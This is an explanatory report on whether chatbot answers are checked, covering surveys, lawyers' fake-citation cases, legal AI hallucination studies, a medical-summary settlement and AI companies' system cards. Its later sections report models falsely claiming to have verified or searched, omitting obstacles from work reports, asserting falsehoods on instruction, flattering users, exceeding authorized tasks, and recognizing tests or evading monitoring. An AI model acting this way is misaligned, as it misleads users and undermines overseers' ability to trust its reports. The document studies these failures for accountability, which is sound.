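In a survey of 2,000 UK adults by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos, 36% said that AI providers should ensure the accuracy of chatbots' answers about the news, and 31% said that the government or regulators should set and enforce the rules (Ponsford, 2025, *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*). The survey also found that 23% thought news providers should be responsible for content associated with their name, even when an AI summary introduced the error.

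Thirty-five percent of respondents agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. ASIS International reports that people in all age groups held the cited source at least partly responsible. That is hard on news organizations, because their journalists don't see a chatbot's garbled summary of their work before readers do. The finding is consistent with CNTI's interviews, in which people judged an answer by the names in its list of sources. If a familiar name makes it look as though someone has vouched for an answer, some readers will blame that source when the answer is wrong.

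People blame the AI developer less when another business has put the chatbot on its own website. In March 2024, YouGov asked more than 18,000 people in 17 markets who was most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information. Its example was an airline whose chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that wasn't available. Fifty-four percent chose the company using the chatbot, 26% the developer and 3% the customer.

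OpenAI both develops and offers ChatGPT, but the share of people who would blame it for a ChatGPT error may be lower than the 80% obtained by adding the first two figures. An airline knows its own fares, so customers can expect its chatbot to state them correctly. People may be more forgiving of a general chatbot that gets an obscure date wrong, and more inclined to think the user should have looked it up. The survey is also more than two years old. Its most durable result may be that people judged chatbots much like other channels: 71% said companies should generally be responsible for incorrect information from their chatbots, compared with 76% for customer service staff and 79% for websites.

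The seriousness of the harm presumably matters too. DOAR (2026), a consulting company that advises lawyers on trials, surveyed 1,010 Americans eligible for jury service about suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Two-thirds said the companies that own the chatbots should bear responsibility when their systems play a role in a suicide. This wording assumes that the chatbot contributed to the death, which the two sides would probably dispute in a real trial. We also can't infer from this result how jurors would treat a wrong tax deadline. DOAR found that people who use AI regularly or know it well were less likely to hold the companies responsible, so a survey that includes only users may understate how many people would do so.

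### Whether users think checking is their own job

In an April 2026 survey by the security company F-Secure, 89.5% of chatbot users in the US and UK said that they are responsible for checking answers (*AI chatbots*, 2026). This at first seems to contradict the blame surveys. F-Secure also surveyed people who don't use chatbots, but the results on checking come only from the users, who numbered a little over a thousand.

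F-Secure describes the 89.5% both as people who assign themselves "full or partial" responsibility and as people who say the responsibility is "fully or mostly" theirs. Someone who thinks users and companies should share the work equally fits the first description but not the second. F-Secure also contrasts the user's responsibility with the AI chatbot's and leaves out the company's staff, so a respondent who believed that OpenAI employees review answers may have had no way to say so.

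Even on the stronger reading, users can accept that they ought to check and still blame the company for a mistake. The DRCF's respondents similarly gave most of the responsibility for preventing harm from AI to the companies that develop the tools or make them available, and some to the user. Opinions varied more in Kwesi and colleagues' interviews about privacy and mental health. Of the 21 participants, 11 held the manufacturers chiefly responsible for protecting data, six said users and four said the government.

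If nearly all users consider checking their own job, few can be relying on the company to do all of it. This is some of the best evidence that users don't widely believe somebody reviews every answer, although some may say checking is their job to sound responsible. Only 29.9% say they regularly check answers, while 34.6% sometimes do and 35.5% rarely or never do.

F-Secure sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbot users are at risk, but the reasons users gave for not checking answers are believable enough. The most common was having no reliable source to check against (37.5%), followed by the answer already seeming good enough (34.4%). Only 19.2% said checking takes too long. Asked separately why they don't question answers further, 47.3% said they stop once a response sounds right. Users could have any of these reasons without believing that someone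 else has checked the answer. People can know that checking is their responsibility and still not do it, particularly when they asked the chatbot because they didn't know where else to look.

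## What lawyers, doctors and other professionals have assumed

Most chatbot users accept that they are responsible for checking its answers. Lawyers and doctors have a professional duty to check, and those who don't sometimes have to explain, in writing or under oath, what they thought the chatbot was doing. These explanations are far more detailed than poll answers. But they come from people who were caught and had good reason to make their mistake sound innocent, so some may be untrue, and they can't show how common a belief is.

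### The lawyer who thought ChatGPT was a search engine

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, but his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. So he used ChatGPT, which he had never tried before but had heard about from the press and his family. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel quotes Schwartz's June 2023 testimony that he "falsely assumed" ChatGPT "was like a super search engine".

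Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point and then typed requests such as "show me more cases". ChatGPT made up cases in response, and he cited them in a court filing in March 2023, although he had only excerpts of the supposed decisions.

Schwartz's belief resembles the database theory that many Americans chose in Searchlight's poll. He assumed that ChatGPT could only retrieve real cases, so any case it produced had to exist somewhere. He confirmed two of the cases on his firm's research service, but couldn't find one called *Varghese*. He took the failed search to mean only that the case was hard to get. "Maybe it's unpublished," he remembered thinking. "Maybe it was appealed."

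His colleague Peter LoDuca made the more ordinary assumption that he could trust a man he had worked with for more than 25 years. LoDuca had to sign the filing because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that court. He read it for style but looked up none of the cases. The filing cited cases that didn't exist even though a second lawyer had reviewed it and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true.

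Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to supply copies, and LoDuca sent excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz later claimed that until May he "still could not fathom" that ChatGPT could produce several fictitious cases. Castel called this "highly dubious" and rejected it, because by then Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, knew that the court couldn't find the cases either, and had failed to find two of them himself. Schwartz had also given two accounts of asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, saying first that its assurances had misled him and then that they had confirmed his suspicion that it was unreliable.

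Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to their client and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. But he wrote that poor research alone would have been unreasonable but not bad faith, and he based the finding against Schwartz on what Schwartz hid and misstated afterwards. So the case is fairly good evidence that a lawyer with about 30 years' experience started out with a false idea of how ChatGPT works, but weak evidence that he still held it two months later.

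### Invented citations since then

American lawyers have been warned repeatedly about AI hallucinations since 2023. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) note in *Hallucination-Free?* that Chief Justice John Roberts mentioned them in his 2023 annual report, and that by May 2024 more than 25 federal judges had told lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Some lawyers still filed fake citations. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, punished two Tennessee lawyers for more than 24 of them, according to Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*.

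A few weeks later the same court decided *United States v. Farris* (2026). Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, had filed two briefs for a man appealing a drug-trafficking sentence. The judges grew suspicious because the first brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", and CoCounsel is the AI tool of the legal research service Westlaw. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* reports that the first brief contained three quotations that don't appear in the sources it named, and that both briefs misrepresented two of the court's own rulings. Howe said he had never used CoCounsel in this way for an appeal and didn't otherwise know the program, according to EDRM's *“Hallucinations” by West’s CoCounsel?*. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment, as the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) records.

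Howe's excuse, that he was unfamiliar with the program, is vaguer than Schwartz's. He may have believed that Westlaw had checked the text, or he may not have thought about it. But his tool did have a real library of case law behind it, and the errors Law360 lists concern what sources said rather than whether they exist. A lawyer who only confirms that each cited case is real would miss these errors.

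Judges' own staff have made similar mistakes. In letters requested by a US senator, two federal judges explained how their chambers had issued faulty orders in the summer of 2025. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against a rule he had given his staff only orally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order from public information on the case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the errors in the two orders, including misquoted state law, references to people unconnected to the case, and fake quotes attributed to defendants.

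Both judges say in their letters that drafts normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but that an early draft went onto the public record without it. Neither says what the intern or the clerk believed about the chatbot. Readers of a federal court order have better reason than almost any chatbot user to assume that somebody checked it, but here that assumption was false. In Neals's case, the defense lawyers took three weeks to write in about the errors. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printout of each cited case.

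Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public list of such cases. According to a blog post by the vendor Vaquill, the list contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. An earlier version had 1,352.

We can't tell from these numbers how often legal filings contain invented citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that a court dealt with silently. Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI either, so we can't calculate a rate. If people in the US had filed a million documents with AI help and courts had caught every bad one, the 1,492 American cases would imply a rate of about 0.15%. If people had filed only 100,000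 such documents and courts had caught one bad filing in twenty, the same count would imply a rate of about 30%.

Growth in the list is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from wider use of AI, worse habits or more suspicious judges. Even so, Alexi, which sells a legal AI tool, cites a 250% rise in cases in its marketing. Riana Pfefferkorn's October 2025 analysis of the list, which Willison quotes, found that most of the American cases involved people without a lawyer, so the list isn't mainly a record of professionals.

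### Legal tools sold as free of hallucinations

A lawyer who distrusts ChatGPT might still trust an expensive tool from an established legal publisher. For a time the publishers encouraged this, and customers who believed that someone had verified the tools were relying on the vendors' own claims, which Magesh and colleagues collected. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" and said that every request passed at least five "crucial checkpoints". Casetext, which made the original CoCounsel, said in 2023 that the tool "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and bought Casetext, referred to built-in "checks and balances".

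Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested three of the tools in spring 2024 with 202 legal questions. They took 40 unchanged from a legal benchmark and a bar exam course, and wrote or adapted the rest. They registered the questions before the test so that they couldn't choose them based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 covered simple facts about a case, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded each answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it included anything false or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. A separate grader regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time.

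| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column, which is calculated from the other three, changes the comparison considerably. Ask Practical Law AI had a hallucination rate similar to that of Lexis+ AI, but it kept that rate down by failing to give a complete answer to most questions. All three tools hallucinated less often overall than GPT-4 without search. But the two Thomson Reuters tools also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and when they did answer, they were not significantly more reliable.

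These rates are probably higher than a lawyer would see in everyday work, because many of the questions targeted known weak points. The scoring was also strict, since one false statement was enough to fail a whole answer. This put Westlaw's tool at a disadvantage because its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. But the tools did best on the false-premise questions, even though they look most like traps.

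LexisNexis could still defend its slogan on a narrow reading. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge. The link worked and the citation was genuine, so it was free of hallucination in LexisNexis's sense. The company later said that it promised real linked citations and "not perfection". It guaranteed that the document existed, but many buyers presumably took this to mean that the document supported the answer, which is what a lawyer needs to know.

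One of Westlaw's safeguards may have made errors harder to catch. Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag, and Magesh and colleagues suspect that its AI tool suppressed citations to those cases. In several answers, the tool repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing it, so a lawyer reading the answer had no link that would have exposed the error.

The journal version of *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives the same error rates of 17% to 33%, but the tests date from 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released that August. The marketing has become more careful in places. Thomson Reuters' *Beyond chatbots* says that CoCounsel "reduces hallucination risk", although the company's *AI legal research comparison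 for small law firms* also invites readers to "cite with confidence".

Newer tools have done well in independent testing. In October 2025 Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four AI products (ChatGPT and the specialist tools Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with lawyers working without AI on 200 US legal research questions. The AI products matched or beat the lawyers and scored within four points of each other, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi reports that it scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. These results weaken the assumption that a lawyer's review guarantees a correct answer. They also weaken the assumption that specialist products are far more trustworthy than general chatbots, although Alexi says that it cited valid law somewhat more often than ChatGPT did.

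Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* observed that the market leaders were absent. Lawyers choosing between Westlaw and Lexis therefore learn nothing about either from this test. At least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The vendor may have objected to the method, but if vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to make the industry look better than it is.

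### What the Pieces Technologies error rate measured

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions for doctors and nurses. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company, saying that this and similar figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

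Healthcare Dive reported the company's account of its method. Pieces selected summaries at random, and a second AI compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries and corrected them. The resulting rate includes a severe error only if the second AI notices it and the physician agrees, and it excludes omissions and milder mistakes. If the AI screen misses nine severe errors out of ten, a measured rate of 1 in 100,000 means a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

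Even with a perfect screen, Pieces would also need to examine about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by then, so a sample that large is possible, but only if software does nearly all the reading.

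Pieces Technologies (2023) had made a much weaker claim about a year earlier, in August 2023, when it put its severe hallucination rate at less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred times the later figure. The company said then that the rate was improving rapidly, so the later figure could reflect real progress. The same press release mentioned "human-in-the-loop supervision", which a nurse could easily take to mean that a person had read the summary on the screen. But under the system described in 2024, a physician saw only the summaries that the software had both sampled and flagged.

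The release also contains a rare statement of why a senior doctor trusted the product. Nicholas Desai, chief medical officer at a Houston Methodist hospital, said that the response from users was "further reinforced by the low percentage of edits" clinicians had made. Clinicians may have made few edits because the summaries were accurate, or because they were busy, assumed the summaries were accurate and didn't look closely. In the second case, the hospital was treating its staff's trust as proof that the trust was justified. Pieces chose the quotation for a press release, so Desai may well have had better reasons that the company left out.

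A rate for severe hallucinations can leave out more common errors. Stanford University (2026) reported that feedback on 100 AI summaries from a different hospital tool found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in only 2%, with no severe harm. This doesn't contradict Pieces, because 100 summaries are far too few to detect something that happens once in 100,000. But a doctor who hears the rate for severe hallucinations and concludes that the summaries are almost always right has misunderstood it.

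No court ruled on whether the advertised rate was false. Pieces denied wrongdoing, said the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, and paid no penalty. It agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products and, if it advertises an accuracy figure, to explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) adds that the company could hire an independent auditor instead. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces could ask to end it after one.

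### Where expertise helps

Experts who read the invented material closely tend to notice, as Avianca's lawyers did after two weeks. In the invented *Varghese* opinion, a claim over a man's death turns into a complaint by a different man who missed a flight, and one of the three judges on the supposed panel belonged to another court. Castel described the legal analysis as "gibberish". LoDuca could have seen this if he had read the opening passages.

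Some errors are harder to catch than others. Westlaw's tool gave Magesh and colleagues an answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which most law students would know is impossible. The tool also gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's actual decision in a case called *Robers*. To catch that error, a lawyer has to know the case already or read it, and lawyers buy research tools partly to avoid that reading.

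Legal or medical training helps much less in finding out what a vendor has checked. A lawyer may know that language models invent things but still can't tell from the answer on the screen whether any of LexisNexis's five checkpoints compared it with its source. Thomson Reuters refused the Stanford team access to Westlaw's tool three times and granted it only after the team had published its first results. A doctor who reads a Pieces summary can't see whether it was in the sample. Professionals have to ask the vendor or treat every answer as unchecked.

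Neals and Wingate both mention in a footnote that the vendor of their citation-checking software has built AI into it, and that their clerks therefore have to verify the software's work as well.

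## What AI companies test before release

Lawyers and doctors have trouble finding out what the vendor of a specialist tool has checked, but the developers of general chatbots publish much more. OpenAI and its American competitor Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, release system cards with their main models, and Google releases similar documents called model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. These documents show that companies do test chatbots before release, but they contain little information about how often an ordinary answer is false.

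### From human ratings to the decision to release

Testing overlaps with training at first, because people's ratings of a model's answers are also used to train it. Those ratings depend on the raters' instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, they told their labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness while rating answers for training, and to reverse that order in the final evaluation. A labeler following the training instructions could reasonably have preferred a useful answer with a small mistake to an unhelpful one with none.

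Anthropic now hires workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. Its short description of these workers doesn't include their number or what they should do when they can't tell whether an answer is true. Anthropic and OpenAI also train their models to follow a published statement of how the models should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls a Model Spec. But better ratings don't necessarily mean better knowledge. Türkoğlu describes an experiment in which Zheng and colleagues trained a model on selected conversations. The model's score on a conversation test rose, but its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed.

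Automated tests come next and provide most of the numbers in a system card. Companies often run them on the model without its surrounding safeguards to see how it behaves if the filters fail. This is a sensible precaution for dangerous requests, but it is less helpful for judging how accurate the finished product is.

Outsiders also do some of the testing, although Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. Its outside testers included METR, a research organization that studies what AI systems can do on their own. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the security company Gray Swan tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in the material it was working on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The British government's AI Security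 Institute and the research group Apollo Research examined whether Astra behaves as intended. These tests have little to do with whether a chatbot gets everyday facts right, such as a tax deadline.

Companies also let a limited group try a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's engineers using the new model for large software projects before its release. Customers with early access to the earlier Fable 5 ran their own tests, and Anthropic printed their comments in its launch announcement, though a launch announcement is unlikely to include many complaints. OpenAI simulated a trial by having Astra work through more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol, but the requests OpenAI's programmers make are very different from the public's.

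OpenAI makes the final decision on whether to release a model using its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Astra was the first model OpenAI released to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so the company had to strengthen its protections before launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar purpose. Neither framework sets a maximum error rate for ordinary answers.

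### How a benchmark of short questions scores accuracy

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, is a benchmark of more than 4,000 short factual questions, each with a single agreed answer. The model normally has to answer without searching. A second model then grades each response against the reference answer. A response is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with hedging. It counts as not attempted if the model declines to answer or never commits to an answer.

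Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 such questions. Both can reliably answer the same 400, and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the other 600 correctly. The first model declines to answer those 600, so it scores 40% and gives no wrong answers. The second guesses on all of them, which adds 120 correct answers and 480 wrong ones. It scores 52% and ranks 12 points higher on accuracy, even though it can't reliably answer any more questions than the first.

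OpenAI published a real case of this in September 2025, comparing two of its smaller models on SimpleQA in a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* also gives the error rates.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score if each wrong answer costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

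The older model scores two points higher on accuracy, but it makes almost three times as many false statements. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues propose to fix this by telling the model in advance how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses p points, a guess with probability q of being right earns q − (1 − q)p on average. That is more than zero, the score for not answering, only if q is above p/(1 + p). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty built into existing, widely followed benchmarks. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little good while all the prominent benchmarks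 continue to reward guessing.

"I don't know" is a poor answer to some questions, and the right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may be glad of a guess with a 30% chance of being right, but a nurse asking about a dose would not be. Developers could also train a model to admit ignorance regardless of how benchmarks score it, and the newer model in the table shows that they have to some extent. So scoring is probably only part of the reason models guess.

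Scoring only accuracy still rewards guessing. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, which presumably subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. A company that published only accuracy could have presented the same result as an improvement.

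The term "hallucination rate" can be misread. On AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the firm Artificial Analysis, it means the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of about 50% and a hallucination rate of about 89%, according to Aigazine. Out of 100 questions, then, it answered about 50 correctly and 45 wrongly, and didn't give a definite answer to the other five or six.

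Accuracy has improved quickly. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to The Decoder, the same company's FACTS benchmark tests visual understanding, internal knowledge, web search and answers based on a supplied text. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 68.8%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1% and GPT-5 with 61.8%. Some of the FACTS questions are private, so developers can't train on them. These scores are a year old, and today's models very likely do better. People who write benchmarks look for questions that models find hard, so the scores don't mean that about three in ten everyday answers were wrong.

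### Testing on prompts that resemble real use

To estimate how often a chatbot's ordinary answers are wrong, a company has to test it on ordinary questions. Aigazine reports that OpenAI did this for GPT-5.2 in late 2025, using thousands of prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations and an AI model with web access to grade the answers. About 0.8% of the claims were incorrect, and 5.8% of the responses contained at least one major error.

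These two figures are consistent because an answer usually makes several claims. If an answer makes eight claims, each with a 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.992⁸, or about 6%. In practice errors probably cluster, and not every error is major. But a company can truthfully advertise that more than 99% of its chatbot's claims are correct while about one answer in 17 misleads somebody about something important.

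When a grader counts false claims, a declined question adds nothing to the count, whereas SimpleQA has a separate category for it. A chatbot that declines often can therefore have a low error rate, as Ask Practical Law AI did. The grader will also approve a mistake if it relies on the same incorrect web page as the chatbot.

### What the newest cards report about accuracy

The hallucinations chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't contain such an estimate. OpenAI tested Astra on past ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than Sol, especially at settings that give the model little time to reason. OpenAI warns that the rates "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production", because it chose conversations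 especially likely to produce errors.

Testing on real failures is useful, but this selection has two problems. Users can't flag errors they don't notice, so the test probably contains too few plausible errors. It also favors new models, because every conversation in it went wrong with an earlier model. A new model that was no more accurate overall would make many of its mistakes on other questions. If some of the flagged answers came from Sol, part of Astra's advantage over Sol comes from how the conversations were selected. The text of the chapter doesn't include the number of conversations or who graded the answers.

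OpenAI's other recent cards follow the same pattern. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from early October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from later that month, both list only testing on flagged conversations under hallucinations in their tables of contents. OpenAI thus appears to have told the public more about ordinary errors in GPT-5.2 than in these later models.

The Astra card also describes two tests relevant to what people believe about checking. In one, OpenAI gave the model a task that would normally require a search, disabled the search tool and counted how often the final message didn't mention this. Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. In the other, OpenAI looked for false reports about coding work, including false claims to have verified something, and Sol's rate was four times Astra's. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty and left out the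 standard instructions that discourage it in its own products, so the rates will be lower in normal use. Still, a chatbot that claims to have looked something up when it hasn't will mislead even users who understand how grounding works.

The card has more detail about health. HealthBench Professional grades a model's answers to clinicians against a list of criteria, and Astra scored 64.7 out of 100. One answer can satisfy some criteria and miss others, so the score isn't the percentage of answers that were right. Long answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points from 68.2. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results on 22 September, nearly three weeks after the launch, because it had set up the test wrongly.

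Anthropic lists the change in factual answers among the main findings of its card, but the summary gives only the direction of the change. It also admits that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. A business that builds a chatbot on Claude can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. Mythos 5.1 more often follows such instructions when they tell it to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the harm to be low. Benchmarks of factual knowledge can't detect this, because the model knows the right answer. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic also distinguished two kinds of hallucination for an earlier model: false statements about the world and false statements about material the user supplied.

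Google's documents are harder to use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says model cards are meant to provide essential information, including "known limitations". But in *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the entry for known limitations refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* refers to the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash for details of the software. This avoids repetition when little has changed, but readers have to work out whether a limitation of the old model still applies to the new one. Google also issues cards frequently. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists at least six new or updated cards for Gemini models between late August and early November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon.

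OpenAI and Anthropic both replaced their best models in November. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, published on 17 November, puts the assessment of dangerous capabilities near the front. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the company's seven headline findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and none of them concerns factual accuracy. The closest finding is that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 has a section on honesty, one of more than 30 topics that Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

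### How much of the testing concerns ordinary answers

The contents pages of these cards give a rough idea of the companies' priorities. In OpenAI's Astra card, the chapter on hallucinations starts on page 19, and the discussion of alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developers intend, starts on page 20. Alignment and the related problem of monitoring the model's reasoning take up about 50 pages. The assessment of dangerous capabilities starts on page 71.

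Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has about 192 pages between its introduction and its appendix. They divide roughly as follows.

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks and hacking ability | 45 |
| Alignment, apart from honesty | 44 |
| Performance on coding, science, office work and other tasks | 40 |
| Harmful requests, bias, misuse and hijacking | 31 |
| The model's own welfare | 27 |
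| Honesty, apart from factual hallucinations | 4 |
| Factual hallucinations | 1 |

Page counts are a crude measure, because a test with thousands of questions can fit in one paragraph while a single hacking experiment may need several pages. Some of the 40 pages on performance cover tests in which the model has to get facts right, such as HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. But even if all 40 pages counted as accuracy testing, danger, misuse and alignment would still fill about three times as many.

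This emphasis is reasonable, because helping somebody make a biological weapon would be far worse than giving the wrong closing time for a museum, and some laws now require companies to document the gravest risks. But most users have a different question, which is whether a chatbot's answers are true. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven "most important things to know" about the safety of Astra's launch. They cover hacking, attempts to get around the model's rules, alignment, monitoring, the model's ability to evade monitoring, conduct in browsers and workplaces, and high-risk conversations. None of the seven is about whether Astra's answers are true, though someone who hears that OpenAI has tested Astra thoroughly for safety might assume that was included.

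### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. It explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the most candid accounts of a release that any AI company has published.

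The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal to training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so training on the ratings made the model agree more.

OpenAI then put the update through its usual review. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't include one for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to weigh against the favorable results. It released the update based on those results and later called the decision "the wrong call".

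The rollout finished on 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial measured much the same thing as the new training signal, which was whether people liked the answers, so it was not independent confirmation. A model trained to please users will do well when users judge it. The experts' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on whether users liked the answers, and OpenAI gave it too little weight.

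Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems block a launch, even when user trials look good. Other developers also test for sycophancy. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model had improved markedly on Sonnet 4.6 in hallucination and sycophancy.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

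In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, about a month after GPT-6 Astra (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

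Holding back a finished model is expensive, especially when competitors release new ones every couple of months, so OpenAI's decision to do so is good evidence that its tests are more than a formality. OpenAI went ahead with another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra, and published its card on 26 October. The next Astra came out in November as GPT-6.2.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the standard was. Companies write system cards for models they release, so the results that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from being released can't be compared with those of the models that passed. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. A model that can recognize a test may behave better in it than with users, which makes a passing result less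 reassuring.

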